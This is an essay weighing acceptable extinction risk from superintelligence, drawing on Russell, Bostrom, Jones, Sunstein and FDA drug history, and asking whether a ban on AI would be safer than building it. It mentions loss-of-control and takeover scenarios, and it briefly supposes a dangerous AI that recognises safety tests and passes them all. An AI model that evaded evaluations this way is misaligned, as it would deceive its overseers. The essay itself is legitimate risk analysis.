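Stuart Russell has given a figure for the risk he would accept. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million per year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Because extinction is worse, he sets its limit between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". In PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he puts the limit closer to one in 100 million per year.

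Russell's starting point is debatable. The meltdown limit that Tegmark cited, one in 10,000 per year, is a thousand times more lenient than his. If Russell had started from that limit and made the same adjustment, his limit for extinction would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year.

Russell's adjustment is also surprisingly small, because his limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. Suppose a bad meltdown kills 4,000 people (an invented figure). Extinction would kill two million times as many, so a regulator who wanted the same number of expected deaths from both would allow extinction a chance of only one in 20 trillion per year. Russell's limit doesn't follow from the break-even rule or from treating equal expected deaths equally, so it is best understood as a judgement about what people would accept.

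Aaronson wrote that he might tolerate a chance of existential catastrophe as high as 2 percent in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he called this limit his "Faust parameter". By the break-even rule, someone with that limit values the answers at about one forty-ninth of everything that a catastrophe would destroy. Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year adds up to one in a million over a century, so Aaronson's figure is 20,000 times larger. Compton reputedly set a limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb, which is much closer to Russell's.

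Aaronson was describing a personal attitude, and he was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote. A regulator would have to ask whether people who don't share his curiosity should bear the same risk. He also distinguishes this figure from his estimate of the danger, which also happens to be 2 percent.

Many people's estimates are higher than that. According to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Amodei has put the probability that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 percent, Elon Musk at 20 percent, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, at 10 percent. Russell says that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, are in the same range. The table compares several estimates with Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year. Most of the estimates don't specify a period, so the comparison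 relies on a guess that the risk is spread evenly over twenty years.

| Person | Estimated total risk | Risk per year | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.01% | 0.0005% | 500 |
| Aaronson | 2% | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Pichai | 10% | 0.5% | 500,000 |
| Musk | 20% | 1.1% | 1.1 million |
| Amodei | 25% | 1.4% | 1.4 million |
| Tegmark, if AI stays unregulated | 90% | 11% | 11 million |

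These people were not all estimating the same event. Ball meant an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people, Tegmark meant losing control, and Amodei's "catastrophic harm" could include disasters that most people survive. The estimates are also rough. Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI*, jokes that he reached 2 percent by taking the geometric mean of what two groups of friends would consider sane, about 50 percent and about 0.1 percent. Russell says he can't tell what the widely quoted estimates are based on, beyond people's best guesses.

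Even so, better definitions could not close the gap. Ball is among the least worried people in the debate, and his estimate is still 500 times Russell's limit. An optimist who wants to build superintelligence within that limit would have to believe it is far safer than Ball does. Most optimists would do better to argue that the limit is too strict and that the benefits justify a higher one.

Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that Russell has accused AI companies of playing "Russian roulette" with humanity. The comparison is numerically apt, since one bullet in six chambers gives a 17 percent chance of death, which lies between Pichai's estimate and Musk's. By the break-even rule, a 25 percent risk is worth taking only if the loss is less than three times the gain. But a chief executive who believes that figure may keep building because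 he expects his rivals to build superintelligence anyway, so that stopping his own company would leave most of the danger in place. That reasoning may excuse one company, but it is not an argument against a limit that binds all of them.

A limit as low as Russell's also raises the problem that Ord and his co-authors found in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose a developer's argument that its system cannot cause extinction has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If the yearly risk is 1 percent when the argument is mistaken, the overall risk is at least one in 100,000 per year, a thousand times what Russell would allow. The developer would need several independent arguments, each about as good as the best that physicists have produced for a much simpler machine. Until someone can supply them, Russell's standard would block the sale of superintelligence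 about as effectively as Yampolskiy's demand for a machine that never makes a mistake.

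## What each standard costs in forgone benefits

If Russell's limit kept superintelligence off the market, people would also go without any benefits it could have brought. Premise 4 is the claim that these benefits outweigh the harm a ban would prevent.

A regulator can err by permitting something harmful or by refusing something beneficial. With the same evidence, a stricter standard leads to fewer harmful approvals but more mistaken refusals, and only better evidence reduces both.

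Mistaken refusals are harder to detect than mistaken approvals. Doctors can identify the patients a drug kills, and the families can sue. But when a regulator delays an effective drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. A refusal also prevents people from collecting the evidence that would show it was wrong. Other countries often supply that evidence for a drug by approving it earlier, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence would leave no country to compare with.

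### Thalidomide and beta blockers

West German pharmacies began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. By September 1960, when Frances Kelsey of the FDA received the application to sell it in the United States, it had been on the market for almost three years and might well have met a track-record standard. Kelsey kept asking the company for more evidence of safety. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about patients whose nerves the drug seemed to have damaged, and she asked whether it might also harm a fetus. Late that year, doctors in West Germany and Australia connected the drug with missing and shortened limbs in newborn babies.

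Kelsey did not foresee the birth defects and did not need to, because the company had the burden of proof and had not met it. She also did not ask for a guarantee against every way the drug could fail, so the case supports demanding good evidence but not a no-failure standard. American patients gave up fairly little by waiting because they had other sedatives, although the usual ones, barbiturates, were much more likely than thalidomide to kill in an overdose. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962, which is recognition that officials rarely get for approving a good drug promptly.

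Beta blockers, which slow the heart, are a well-known example of the opposite mistake. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for heart attack survivors. Estimates at the time suggested it would save 7,000 to 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors abroad had been using beta blockers for more than ten years, so the economist David Friedman multiplied the yearly figure by the length of the delay and blamed the FDA for close to 100,000 deaths.

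This method counts the whole delay as a mistake, although for much of that time the evidence that beta blockers saved heart-attack survivors was weak. The main timolol trial, with 1,884 Norwegian patients, appeared in April 1981. In it, 98 patients died on timolol and 152 on a placebo. The same yearly figure gives about 4,000 to 6,000 deaths for the seven months between that trial and the approval. American doctors could also prescribe propranolol, a beta blocker that the FDA had already approved for other heart problems. Practolol, which had looked promising in a large trial in 1975, turned out to cause blindness and severe abdominal damage in some patients, so approving it early would have done harm. Friedman could answer that the FDA's rules discouraged companies from running good trials sooner.

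A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up its decisions. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting drugs sooner. They estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years, even if the law was to blame for every drug submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons. The same year, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, which suggested that reviewers had rushed. FDA staff disputed their data. On balance the evidence favours faster review, but the FDA sped up by hiring more people to apply the same standard.

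### Bostrom's surgery patient

Nobody can count patients in this way for superintelligence, so estimates of its forgone benefits have to come from models. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Russell and others have made. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence might learn to prevent many of these causes, so going without it isn't safe either.

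His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, for as long as they live. The average remaining life is then 1 divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

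(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be below about 97 percent. This is the break-even rule with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40.

The limit is much lower if the gain is smaller. If success lengthened the average remaining life to just 60 years, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 percent. Pichai, Musk and Amodei have all given estimates below 33 percent for an AI catastrophe, so by this calculation all three could favour going ahead.

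### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, people can postpone the launch while researchers make it safer. Rearranged a little, his condition for waiting longer is

*rp* > *m*(1 − *p*) − 1/1,400

where *p* is the present risk of a failed launch, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m* is the yearly chance of dying from an ordinary cause. The left side is the risk that another year of safety work would remove. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and so missing a successful launch, minus a small credit for the year of ordinary life.

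Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5 percent. Suppose safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk is now 50 percent, a year's work lowers it by about 5 percentage points and waiting loses little more than 1, so people should wait. If the risk is 10 percent, the work lowers it by about 1 point and waiting loses about 2, so they should launch. The gain from a year's work equals the loss from waiting when the risk is about 19 percent.

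This balance point depends heavily on how fast safety work progresses. It is about 3 percent if researchers halve the risk each year, but 69 percent if they reduce it by only a hundredth each year. Under the model, it is therefore better to accept a very high risk when safety research is slow, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

The table shows some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the last column, Bostrom discounts the future at 3 percent a year, so each year of life counts about 3 percent less than the year before.

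| Risk if launched now | Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Discounting matters so much because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At a 3 percent discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Discounting can also have the opposite effect if life after the launch would be far better than life now, because an impatient person would want the better life to start soon.

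Bostrom's figure of 2.5 percent overstates the loss from waiting, at least in the early years. His own count of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. The figures differ because most people die late in life, whereas the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. With 0.8 percent in the formula, the balance point in the example falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the world should then wait roughly ten years instead of eight months, even counting only people now alive.

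Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety work speeds up once a system is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself. In his examples, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first few months, by 25 percent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and pause for a few months, or a little over a year, before releasing it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The rates are guesses, and the plan assumes that a system can do no damage during the pause.

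In another version, researchers test the system repeatedly and launch it sooner if it passes. A system with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30 percent of the time. This version leaves out the case Yudkowsky worries about most, a dangerous system that recognises the tests and passes all of them.

### The people Bostrom leaves out

All these calculations count only people now alive. Bostrom says so in his subtitle, leaves future generations for later work, and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part first, and has nightmares about policymakers taking it literally.

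Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to react with disbelief rather than accept even a 1 percent chance. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and he builds a mild version of this reluctance into his later calculations. But the people in his models still don't care whether humanity continues after they die.

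Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and Häggström thinks that anyone who wants to launch superintelligence should need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He does not ask for everyone's agreement, because that would amount to a blanket prohibition. The surgery comparison is weakest here, since the few people who decide would be gambling with everyone else's lives. But people who die during a delay may not have agreed to it either. A majority vote would give the decision more authority, but it would not show that launching or delaying was wise.

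One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew a more disturbing conclusion from a footnote. In it, Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. If a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and the other 3 percent lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years. That is more than the 40 years expected without a launch, so the massacre would raise life expectancy. The reader argued that a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the survivors of a massacre could at least have children and rebuild.

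Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes even if everyone had the same chance of surviving. These are reasonable answers, but they mean that life expectancy alone can't settle the question. And if it is wrong to kill some people so that others live longer, a company also needs a justification for exposing everyone to a large risk of death.

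The same reader reran Bostrom's timing model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, so in this model people with a little concern for the future can gain a great deal of safety for a modest loss of life expectancy.

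Bostrom had himself made the case for future generations more than twenty years earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the nearby galaxies. By its most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should still accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so that delay would use up only 1 percent of a billion-year future.

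He also wrote in 2003 that anyone who counts only existing people has to balance safety against speed, because those people might die of old age before the benefits arrive. His two papers are therefore compatible, and their advice differs because he counts different people in each.

Even someone who counts every future person should not wait forever. If humanity never developed the technology to settle other galaxies, it would forgo the lives people could have lived there, just as it would by dying out. Other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, also add up during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these background dangers against the risk of launching AGI. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more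 risk. A few percent is much less than Bostrom's limits for existing people, but vastly more than Russell would allow.

### Jones on wealth and extinction

People also hope that AI will make them rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for that wealth. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.

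Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, and extinction is valued as a loss of six years' consumption. Each extra year of use then brings a gain of 10 percent of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6 percent, so people should go ahead. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent and they should shut the AI down at once. The decision can therefore depend on a difference in risk that nobody knows how to measure.

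Even if the annual risk of extinction is only 1 percent, people should eventually stop using the AI. As they get richer, more money adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. How soon they should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. If each doubling of income brings the same improvement in well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but would run a 33 percent risk of extinction. Economists often assume that the benefit of extra money shrinks faster than that. Under a common version of this assumption, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a risk of about 4 percent.

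In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start and calculates the largest risk worth taking. The table's columns correspond to different assumptions about how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Value falls slowly | Value falls fast | Value falls very fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
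| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If extra money quickly becomes less valuable as people get richer, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because a person can enjoy only so much of it. Medical progress justifies a much larger risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The optimists' case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

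Jones also points out that how much risk people should accept from AI depends on their circumstances. Extra money is worth most to the poor, so they have more reason to gamble on AI than the rich do. Bostrom makes a similar point about the old and the sick, who may not live to benefit from a later, safer launch. A young, healthy and comfortable person who supports a long delay is asking these groups to bear much of the loss.

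One of Jones's results seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*. When he gives more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk falls if AI brings only wealth, as one would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because future generations would live longer too, and Jones assumes that without AI they never will. His model doesn't include the option of adopting AI later, when it might be safer. He acknowledges this, and says it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further.

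### Benefits lost and benefits delayed

Bostrom's 97 percent and Jones's 90 percent both come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. That comparison fits a permanent ban such as Yampolskiy's. A condition that researchers could meet in ten years would only delay the benefits by ten years. The delay would hardly matter to someone born in the year 3000, but it would matter a great deal to the people who died in the meantime. About 620 million people would die in those ten years at the present rate, although nobody knows how many of them a superintelligence could have saved.

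Premise 4 therefore depends partly on how long the condition would remain unmet. A pessimist who says the safety problem has a solution should be willing to estimate how long it will take to find, since the forgone benefits grow every year.

Superintelligence may also be unnecessary for some of these benefits. Some readers objected that Bostrom presents a choice between superintelligence and no progress, when narrower AI could do a good deal for medicine. Bostrom agrees that such medical progress would change his results. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. He models the pace of safety research in detail but does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

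In his first model, with a 3 percent discount rate, the highest acceptable risk was about 44 percent. Changing the model so that narrower AI doubles the average remaining life from 40 years to 80 would lower that limit to about 28 percent, because people would gain less from superintelligence and have more to lose.

Bostrom doubts that narrower AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But treatments designed by a superintelligence might face some of the same delays, which he ignores by having the death rate fall at launch in his model. Narrower AI may still never achieve what he hopes for from superintelligence. A program that predicts how proteins fold can help chemists find a drug, but stopping ageing may require a much more general understanding of the body.

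A rule against every kind of harm would also deprive people of the benefits of such narrow tools. A rule against only total loss would leave most of these tools legal, so people would forgo only what superintelligence would add to them. Optimists who say we would lose every future cure under the pessimists' position are counting many cures that most pessimists would allow.

Premise 4 is convincing against a no-failure standard that covers every kind of harm. It is also convincing against almost any long delay if the risk is as low as Ball believes, but not if the risk is as high as Tegmark believes and researchers are reducing it at a reasonable pace. Between those estimates, whether a delay is justified depends on how much weight we give future generations and on what narrower AI can achieve in the meantime.

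### The four standards compared

| Standard | Mistake it risks most | Who bears the cost | When it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-failure | Refusing something good | People who are old, ill or poor now, and future generations if the refusal becomes permanent | The failure would be irreversible, and people lose little by waiting or have a good substitute |
| Tolerable-risk | Refusing something good if the limit is too strict, or permitting something harmful if the limit is too lenient or the risk estimate is wrong | People waiting for the benefits if the limit is too strict, and everyone exposed to the danger if it is too lenient | Experts can estimate the risk reliably, and people broadly agree on a limit |
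| Benefit-risk | Permitting something harmful because the regulator overestimates the benefits or leaves some victims out | People whose losses the regulator does not count, such as future generations | The same people receive the benefits and run the risk, and both are measurable |
| Track-record | Permitting something harmful that has not yet shown its danger | Early users and bystanders, or everyone if the failure is a total loss | Failures are small, appear early and leave time to correct them |

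## Whether a ban on advanced AI would pass the same test

Refusing to build something can also cause deaths. If a town turns down a footbridge because nobody can rule out a collapse, traffic will keep killing people who cross the road. A council that counted any death as a failure, and held its own refusal to the same no-failure standard, could neither build the bridge nor refuse it. Optimists likewise argue that a ban on advanced AI could fail, so a standard that rejects every option that could fail would reject the ban along with the technology.

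### The weak and strong precautionary principles

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein worked this argument out in detail against the precautionary principle, the idea that officials should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) separates weak versions of the principle from strong ones. A weak version holds only that a lack of proof is no excuse for doing nothing. The usual example is the Rio Declaration of 1992, which asks for cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Sunstein calls the weak version a truism, though a useful one when companies demand certainty before they accept any rule.

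The strong version of the principle, as he defines it, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter statement of his case, the strong version differs from the weak one in that it is not limited to serious or irreversible damage and it reverses the burden of proof. Some formulations come very close to a no-failure standard. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth told a US Senate subcommittee that an activity with uncertain but possibly significant dangers should not go ahead until science shows "that the damage will not occur".

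The Hawaii AI bill that Reason attacked describes the principle in almost the same words as Sunstein, except that the possible risk has to be "substantial". Sunstein described his version in order to reject it, but the bill's drafters endorsed a very similar one.

### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein's objection to the strong principle is that it gives no direction at all, not that it is too cautious, because regulation creates risks too and the principle forbids those as well. Regulation can deprive people of a benefit that would have protected them, as when long drug trials keep a good medicine from patients. It can also lead people to switch to something worse, as when a country that bans nuclear power burns more coal. In 2001, when American officials were debating whether to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, the head of the Environmental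 Protection Agency said that treatment costs had already closed some water companies, and that their customers had dug wells with even more arsenic in them.

He thinks people overlook this because they look at one danger at a time, dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and tend to assume that nature is harmless until somebody interferes with it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the reply that Sunstein attacked a straw man. His argument works only if any risk at all triggers the principle and acting is usually about as dangerous as not acting. Most formulations mention severe dangers, and one option is usually more dangerous than the other. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, adds that the strong principle makes firms investigate their products before anyone is hurt, without calling for an end to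 all risk or ignoring trade-offs. This is a good defence of a rule about who must supply the evidence, but it doesn't help Yampolskiy, who wants every failure ruled out.

A defender of the no-failure standard could also reply that it applies only to the systems people build, so it doesn't apply to a ban, and anyone can meet it by building nothing. This removes the contradiction, but the defender still has to explain why AI must pass the test and a ban need not. One possible reason, mentioned in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to do them good. On that view, a cure that never arrives counts for less than a death caused by a product the government allowed. This reason no longer applies if the government itself causes harm, for example by starting a war to enforce the ban.

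### What Sunstein accepts for catastrophes

Sunstein later defended stricter rules for some dangers in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that when a harm may be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later, as an investor pays for the right to decide at a future date. He also thinks special precautions against the worst case make sense when a catastrophe is possible.

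*We simply do not know* (2024) considers dangers to which nobody can assign a probability, and gives AI as a possible example. It concludes that maximin can be reasonable for them. Maximin works best when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's and people give up little by being careful, which is close to Gardiner's conditions. The paper argues that strong protective measures are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and it accepts ("so be it") that people may end up taking too many of them.

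He warns that removing the worst cases from AI would also remove "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He also warns that a society that spends heavily on each of many catastrophes of unknown probability may have nothing left for dangers that are merely very bad but 90 percent likely. He notes that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which earlier writers used to illustrate maximin, now look badly out of date as examples. Although he is best known for calling precaution paralysing, he would accept strong measures against AI under some conditions. Whether a ban meets those conditions depends on what the ban itself could lead to.

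### How a ban could go wrong

The most obvious danger is that somebody builds superintelligence in secret. A ban stops only the developers who obey it, and a secret project can't ask outside experts to check its work. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule, and inspectors will find it harder to watch every data centre as training gets cheaper. Governments would then need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the restriction.

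The most common form of this worry is that China would go ahead while America stopped. In Shapira's transcript, Tegmark answers that the Chinese Communist Party likes control and would never let a company build something that had a significant chance of overthrowing it. He calls the race to release an uncontrollable system a "suicide race". This is a good argument about governments that share his view of the danger, but a government that trusts its own scientists to keep control would still have a reason to cheat on a ban.

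Ball worries more about what happens if the ban holds and the one group licensed to do the research has a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. His nightmare is a state in which a few people control a tool of violence, a protected middle class lives off its privileges, and a large underclass has little say over its own life. He said this outcome seemed very likely to him, and that many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make it substantially more likely.

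Mowshowitz denies that the only choices are a race and a global body with unchecked power. He quotes a commenter who observes that countries already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. The call to stop work on mirror bacteria, for instance, gives no laboratory a special licence to make them. But if a ban has no exceptions, nobody can do the research that might justify lifting it. Unless people can learn enough from weaker systems, reducing the danger of a monopoly means waiting longer to lift the ban.

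A ban would also leave people exposed to other dangers that AI might have reduced. For example, an engineered pandemic could kill most of humanity because there was no superintelligence to find a treatment in time. Tegmark would reply that controllable tools can do much to reduce these dangers.

### Relying on one barrier

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to what they call nonproliferation, meaning any policy that tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Export controls and licences are examples, and a ban on superintelligence would probably need both. They argue that such a policy is brittle because it works only until someone leaks a model or a hostile country learns to train one, and by then people have neglected their other defences. If only a few companies may build advanced models, only their employees have the access that much safety research requires. And when many programs depend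 on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, just as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows.

Some invented figures show how a ban could increase the risk. Suppose three independent defences, such as secure software, screening of orders for dangerous DNA, and early-warning systems, each have a 30 percent chance of failing against a dangerous AI. The chance that all three fail is 2.7 percent. Adding a ban with a 10 percent chance of failing reduces the chance that everything fails to 0.27 percent if the other defences stay the same. But if people trust the ban and let those defences decay until each has a 70 percent chance of failing, the chance that everything fails is 3.4 percent, higher than with no ban. The sensible response is to maintain the other defences, which a ban doesn't prevent, but governments may fail to do so.

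Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which they define as both limiting the damage from harm and making harm less likely when a shock comes. The second part still applies when the harm would be a total loss, whereas Wildavsky's capacity to recover does not. Many of the measures they recommend, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help whether optimists or pessimists are right. They admit that others, including competition between developers and the open release of models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They also grant that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation looks appealing and may even be necessary. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so their case against restriction is much weaker for anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive.

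### Whether the standard can be limited to total loss

Pessimists can answer that most of these failures are reversible. A government that banned superintelligence too early could lift the ban, as Congress got rid of the saccharin ban within a year, but nobody could undo a total loss. The ban would then be an option of the kind Sunstein recommends, held in exchange for the forgone benefits. Ball, however, says the FDA's system of large trials on average patients suits modern, personalised treatments badly, yet a whole industry now depends on it and resists change. A ban on superintelligence might likewise outlast the reasons for it.

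They can also limit the no-failure standard to total loss. Most of Sunstein's examples, such as delayed medicines and dirtier power stations, then no longer count as failures. This reply succeeds against the ordinary version of the paralysis argument, because a ban that makes people poorer does not cause a total loss.

Even under a ban, a secret project could build a superintelligence that kills everyone. Enforcement could also lead to war. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. A nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, but nobody can show that it wouldn't.

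Permanent tyranny is a harder case. Pessimists fear losing control mainly because people could never recover from it, and the subjects of a dictator who ruled forever with the help of a monopoly on AI couldn't recover either. A pessimist could still say that this isn't a total loss because a human controls the future, but that would be a weak argument. Tegmark seems to have seen the difficulty. When Shapira asked Ball for his probability of doom, Tegmark asked whether "a permanent 1984" would count.

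A ban therefore fails even the narrower no-failure standard, because nobody can show that all of these routes avoid a total loss. Maximin doesn't support a ban either. In a Lawfare article that recommends maximin for AI, the case for regulation depends on the assumption that regulation reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. If building and banning could both end in a total loss, their worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. When options have roughly equal downsides, Sunstein advises taking the one with the far better upside, which most optimists would say is building superintelligence.

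### Comparing the odds

Pessimists can escape that result by arguing that a total loss is much less likely under a ban. Let *b* be the chance of a total loss if companies build superintelligence openly. Under a ban, let *q* be the chance that someone builds it anyway, *s* the chance that this ends in a total loss, and *e* the added chance of a total loss from the ban's other effects, including war, tyranny and dangers that AI would have removed. The ban lowers the overall risk if, roughly,

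*qs* + *e* < *b*

Suppose a ban has a 30 percent chance of being broken, a secret superintelligence is 95 percent likely to end in disaster, and the ban's other effects add 2 percentage points of risk. The total risk is about 30 percent, which is terrible but about a third of the 90 percent or more that Tegmark expects without regulation. Ball estimates the technology's risk at 0.01 percent, so for him the 2 percent from side effects alone would make the ban about 200 times as dangerous as the technology. By his estimate, even a ban that nobody broke would increase the risk if its side effects had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in a total loss.

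The details of enforcement matter most to people between these two. Someone might think superintelligence carries a 2 percent risk, whoever builds it. If a ban has a 30 percent chance of being broken, that person would put the risk from superintelligence under the ban at 0.6 percent. The ban is then safer if its other effects add less than 1.4 percentage points of risk. A treaty with inspections might stay below that limit, but a policy of bombing other countries' data centres might exceed it.

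Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this comparison of risks. They argue that estimates of AI risk rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, which is why the estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They want policies that do good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. But a comparison can work without exact figures. In *We simply do not know*, Sunstein describes "bounded uncertainty", in which people know only the range a probability falls in. If the risk from building were between 5 and 90 percent, and the risk under a ban between 0.1 and 3 percent, the ban would be safer wherever the true values fell. If the first range has to extend down to Ball's 0.01 percent, the two ranges overlap and are no longer enough to show which option is safer.

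Optimists are therefore right that the no-failure standard cannot justify a ban, since a ban would fail it too. A pessimist who wants a ban has to argue that it is the less dangerous choice, and should say how governments would enforce it and how likely that is to end in war or tyranny. Optimists who say that a possible route to disaster isn't enough to condemn AI can't condemn a ban just because it could lead to tyranny. Ball gave a number for an AI takeover, but he never said how much a licensing system would add to the chance of the tyranny he fears.
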